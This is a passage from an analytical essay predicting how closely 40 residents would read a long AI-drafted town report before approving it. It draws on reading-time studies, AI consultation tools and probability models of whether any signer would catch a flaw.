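| Subject | The organisation's rules | The signers' own views | More, at least for their own part |
| Number of approvers | Each person decides alone | The group decides together | Less, if each relies on the others |
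| Pay and accountability | None | Some approvers have both | More |

People have a reason to read a text they can change, as students on the music site showed when they could edit its terms. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" gives people this ability. It is a language model that drafts a statement from a group's opinions and revises it after the members criticise it. Participants rated its statements above those of human mediators, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Members who have to write a criticism need to read the statement first. But a statement is much quicker to read than a report, so the benefit may not extend to a long text that people can change but don't have to.

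Distrust of AI may not lead to closer reading. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away from the process, the people left to sign the report will trust AI more than the public does.

Sharing a decision reduces the benefit of reading. Suppose that Nadia, who values her time at 10 cents a minute, is one of 40 residents asked to approve a 24,000-word report on the future of their town:

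24,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 101 minutes

Reading the report costs her about $10. If she has a 5% chance of finding something she objects to, and a 10% chance that raising it changes the report, reading is worthwhile only if the change is worth at least about $2,000 to her ($10 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.1). Changing a recommendation for a new road past her house might be worth that much, but changing most recommendations would not. The calculation leaves out civic duty and curiosity, which may matter more here than for a software licence.

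### Time on the report

The predictions below are for Nadia's group and assume that the report arrives as a link with an "Approve" button, that everyone contributed ideas, and that nobody has a particular section to check. "High" confidence means at least a four-in-five chance that the prediction is right, "moderate" means about two in three, and "low" means not much better than even. These levels are judgements, because there is no direct evidence to calculate them from.

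The median signer will spend less than five minutes on the report (high confidence). People spent an average of 35 seconds on research consent forms and 51 seconds on NameDrop's terms. Five minutes is more than eight times the consent-form average, which allows for residents caring much more about their town than students care about a website. Even in five minutes, a signer could read only about 5% of the text.

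Paid or accountable signers will spend longer, but fewer than half of them will spend the full 101 minutes (moderate confidence). Nobody in Rowbotham and colleagues' study spent more than 21.5 minutes on the paper consent form, even with a coordinator present and a test to come. That is enough time to read about a fifth of Nadia's report. Some may have stopped because they had finished the form, so the study can't show how long they would have spent on a longer text. He and colleagues' study is a better guide to what happens as texts accumulate, because the engineers there faced a growing review load and handled it mostly by approving more changes without comment.

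### Early and late sections

If the report is one continuous document, more signers will read a recommendation in the first tenth than one in the last (high confidence). People were less likely to recall a planted phrase from the later sections of consent forms, and in an eye-tracking study by Xiao and colleagues, students paid less attention further down a policy. At 300 words a page, a signer who reads from the beginning for five minutes would stop around page four, so a recommendation on page 70 might have no readers.

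If the report were a web page with a menu of topics, residents would instead open the topic they care about and skip the rest (moderate confidence). The main evidence is that Xiao and colleagues' students did much the same with a privacy policy. In Bowling Green, the most popular category was arts and culture, with 644 ideas, so residents would probably have opened a section on that subject wherever it appeared, but not one titled "Implementation and governance", even if it contained the clause that decides who spends the money.

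People who contributed ideas also have a reason to search for their own. This may raise the access rate above any in the studies of online terms, but it does little to get people to read other sections. A resident who searches for "school crossing" and finds the right paragraph could leave satisfied after a minute.

### Summaries that replace the text

Most signers who read anything will read the summary and little else (moderate to high confidence). Everyone in Perrault and McCullock's study ignored the optional longer text. The summary box in Yu and colleagues' asthma form did not seem to distract participants from the rest, but they were paid to read the form and had all of it in front of them.

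Summaries can also be too long to read. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), on the water industry in England and Wales, has 464 pages and makes 88 recommendations. Its separate summary has 67 numbered pages, which would take about 84 minutes to read at 300 words a page. Signers given a summary that long would probably need a shorter one.

If people stop at the summary, what goes in it matters as much as the recommendations. In the version of Sensemaker that Jigsaw documented in mid-2025, the overview describes the themes people raised but doesn't draw on the "Common Ground" and "Differences of Opinion" sections. Someone who read only the overview would learn what residents talked about but not where they disagreed. A "Top 5 Subtopics" section picks the subtopics with the most statements, which would leave out 65 of the 70 in a report like Bowling Green's. Jigsaw advises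 users to choose the elements that suit their data, and the Bowling Green site did highlight areas of agreement and mixed opinion, so a careful organiser can avoid these omissions.

Readers may also misunderstand the numbers in an overview. Sensemaker puts a percentage beside each topic to show what share of the statements were about it. In Bowling Green, 16% of ideas concerned arts and culture. A hurried reader might think only 16% of residents want more arts funding, or that 16% voted for it, especially if the explanation is on a page they didn't open.

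### Refusals

More than 85% of signers who respond will approve the report as a whole (moderate confidence). Even NameDrop's terms, which required users to give up a child or a kidney, had acceptance rates of 93% and 83%, and a town report is unlikely to contain anything so objectionable. This prediction is most likely to fail if an organised group opposes one recommendation, because its members can tell each other to refuse without reading the rest.

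Signers who can edit the report or vote on each recommendation will raise many more objections than signers who can only accept or reject the whole report (high confidence). Consult's reviewers changed the labels on 40% of responses, even though leaving them alone was the easiest option. They were checking individual labels rather than signing a contract, so the gap between 40% and the refusal rates above is only a rough guide. Many of the changes may also reflect differences of judgement rather than errors, since two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation gave a response exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

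Voting item by item can take a long time. If the report has 60 recommendations and a signer spends 23 seconds on each, the vote takes 23 minutes, much longer than most people spend on anything they sign. Many would probably approve the later items in a row (moderate confidence). Even Consult's reviewers, who worked on the consultation as part of their jobs, said they would prefer not to check every response, though they were uneasy about having no human checks.

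The workload also grows quickly. The government tested Consult on the water commission's call for evidence, which received over 50,000 responses, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*. At 23 seconds each, checking them all would take one person about 320 hours. The press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with human reviewers more closely there than in Scotland, and more closely than two humans agreed with each other. High agreement gives officials a sensible reason to check fewer responses, which makes it less likely that anyone will see the unusual ones.

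### What shortening would change

Cutting Nadia's report to a tenth of its length would greatly increase the share of it that people read, but they would not spend much longer on it (moderate confidence). If each signer spends two minutes on either version, enough to read 476 words, they would read 2% of the 24,000-word report or 20% of the 2,400-word one. A few more signers would reach the end, as more of the Commission's shoppers did with the shortest terms, and the average signer would probably answer more questions about the main proposals correctly.

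A convener who asks for "a somewhat shorter report" should expect almost no change in signers' behaviour (high confidence). Even a 69% cut, which had no detectable effect on understanding in the START trial, would leave 7,440 words, or 31 minutes of reading, and most signers are likely to spend far less time than that.

Simpler wording would help those who read the report (moderate confidence), as it probably did in Emanuel and colleagues' trial. But a drastic cut could lose most of the gain, as their three-page form did. Cutting 24,000 words to 2,400 removes the reasons behind most recommendations and nearly all the minority views, and signers can't object to what the editor took out. A link to the full report would preserve the details, but the evidence on optional links suggests few people would open it.

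A shorter text will probably have a small effect on refusals and could increase or decrease them (low confidence). As with online terms, the effect depends on whether the shorter text makes an unpopular proposal easier to find.

### Whether one of 40 signers will notice

A convener might accept that most people won't read the report and hope that someone in a group of 40 will catch a serious problem. If each signer independently has a chance p of noticing a particular clause, the chance that at least one of them does is

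1 − (1 − p)^40

The term (1 − p)^40 is the chance that all 40 miss it. The values of p in the table are roughly the shares of software shoppers who opened a licence (0.1%), of NameDrop's students who mentioned a planted clause (2%) and of the Commission's shoppers who said they had read all of the long terms (10%).

| Chance that one signer notices | Chance that at least one of 40 notices | Chance that at least one objects, if a quarter of noticers do |
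|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 2% | 55% | 18% |
| 10% | 99% | 64% |

In the middle column, a group looks like a good safeguard once one person in ten reads carefully. But the formula assumes that signers miss things independently, when they mostly miss the same things. If they all start at the beginning and give up after a few pages, p is far lower for a clause near the end than for one near the front, and using the average p for the whole report overstates how well the group guards against problems in the later clause.

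Suppose that 20% of signers notice any given clause in the first half of the report and nobody notices a clause in the second half. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives the group a 99% chance of catching a clause. But the group is almost certain to catch a clause in the first half and certain to miss one in the second, so its chance of catching a clause placed at random is about 50%. The formula also overestimates the group's chance if the report sometimes arrives the night before the vote and nobody has time to open it. Whenever p varies between clauses or occasions, the true average chance is lower than the formula gives for the average p, because raising p helps less when the group is already likely to notice the clause.

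Total reading time also limits how much of the report gets read. If 40 people each spend 51 seconds on it, the average time spent on NameDrop's terms, they spend 34 minutes in total, enough to read about 8,100 words. Even if no two of them read the same sentence, they would cover only a third of the report.

Dividing the report among the 40 signers would remove much of the problem. Each could read a different 600 words in two and a half minutes, or 1,800 words in under eight minutes if the convener wanted three readers for every page. The Bowling Green volunteers did something similar by working in subject groups. But someone who reads only one section can't see that it contradicts another, so at least a few people would still have to read the whole report.

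The last column of the table allows for people who notice a problem and stay silent, as some of NameDrop's students may have done. A signer may think someone else will correct the mistake, or may not want to delay the group. The column assumes, only as an illustration, that a quarter of noticers object, which reduces the chance of an objection from 55% to 18% in the middle row. Even an objection may not change the outcome, since under a rule that passes proposals with more than 75% support, a recommendation would still pass if nine of the 40 voted against it. But one person who speaks up before the vote can alert the other 39, so early objections are worth much more than votes.

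Having 40 readers helps least with omissions. If the model left out Nadia's proposal for a school crossing, only she is likely to notice, because the other 39 signers have no reason to look for it. The chance that anyone notices is therefore roughly the chance that Nadia checks. If that is 10%, adding signers barely changes it, even if there are 400. Sensemaker cites the statements behind some of its summaries so that readers can check them, but readers who do so will only find problems with statements the model used.

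### The case against the analogy

The strongest argument against all these predictions is that people who help to write a report, unlike customers accepting a contract, chose to take part, care about the subject because it is their own town, and can change the outcome. The people with the most responsibility also seem to take it seriously. Scottish officials spent so much effort on Consult's theme lists that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable. Each round was as hard as the last, and some officials worried that the lists had to be perfect because they couldn't edit them after sign-off. In Bowling Green, the volunteer groups met monthly and reviewed the public's ideas together.

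This is a good reason to expect careful reading from small groups with a defined job. But the officials in Scotland were approving lists of 10 to 18 themes per question and responses that were mostly shorter than a paragraph. Only four of them signed off the themes, so each could see that a problem they missed would probably stay in. Nadia's group has a long text, 40 people and no assigned sections. Submitting ideas to a consultation also takes less commitment than joining a working group, and people who submitted one idea may think their part is done.

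Accountability alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch errors either, since physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed most of the errors planted in them. Even the careful Scottish reviewers concluded afterwards that they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less. They may have been right, because the themes they thought were missing had often been on the tool's original longer list. But a team that learns this from one project will check the next one less closely, even if the draft is worse.

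The disagreement is therefore about whether signers treat the report as their own work or as a form to complete. The organiser can influence this by giving people small sections, time and a real chance to make changes, in which case the predictions based on online terms are probably too pessimistic. If the organiser instead sends a link and a button at the end, having contributed an idea months earlier seems unlikely to make much difference.

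### What a high approval rate tells a convener

If all 40 residents approve the report, the convener learns that they were willing to let the project go ahead despite any objections, and perhaps that they trusted the organisers. This is useful because a council that needs support for a plan may care more about goodwill than about whether everyone read page 70.

Unanimous approval says much less about the quality of the text. Suppose that one report in five contains a serious flaw, that nobody objects to a sound report, and that the group objects to a flawed one with the probabilities in the last column of the earlier table. After an approval without objections, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to

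(0.2 × 0.82) ÷ (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

if each signer has a 2% chance of noticing it. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 8%, and with 0.1% it hardly changes. These figures assume independent signers, so the real reduction would be smaller. A convener who knows nothing about how much people read can't tell which of these figures applies.

Approval of the process can also be misleading. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) covers two studies in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money between charities, some with a language model guiding the conversation. Participants consistently preferred the guided discussions, and the main reason they gave was that these were more inclusive. But neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and the groups did not reach significantly more consensus. The 83% of Bowling Green residents who expected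 a better plan may have been right, but their confidence isn't evidence that the report represented them accurately.

A low approval rate is easier to interpret than a high one. People rarely refuse a text they haven't read, so if 15 of 40 residents refuse, something in the title, the summary or the local news has probably upset them, and the convener can ask what it was. If all 40 approve, it is harder to learn anything, because a resident who read for 101 minutes and agreed with every word leaves the same record as one who approved without reading.
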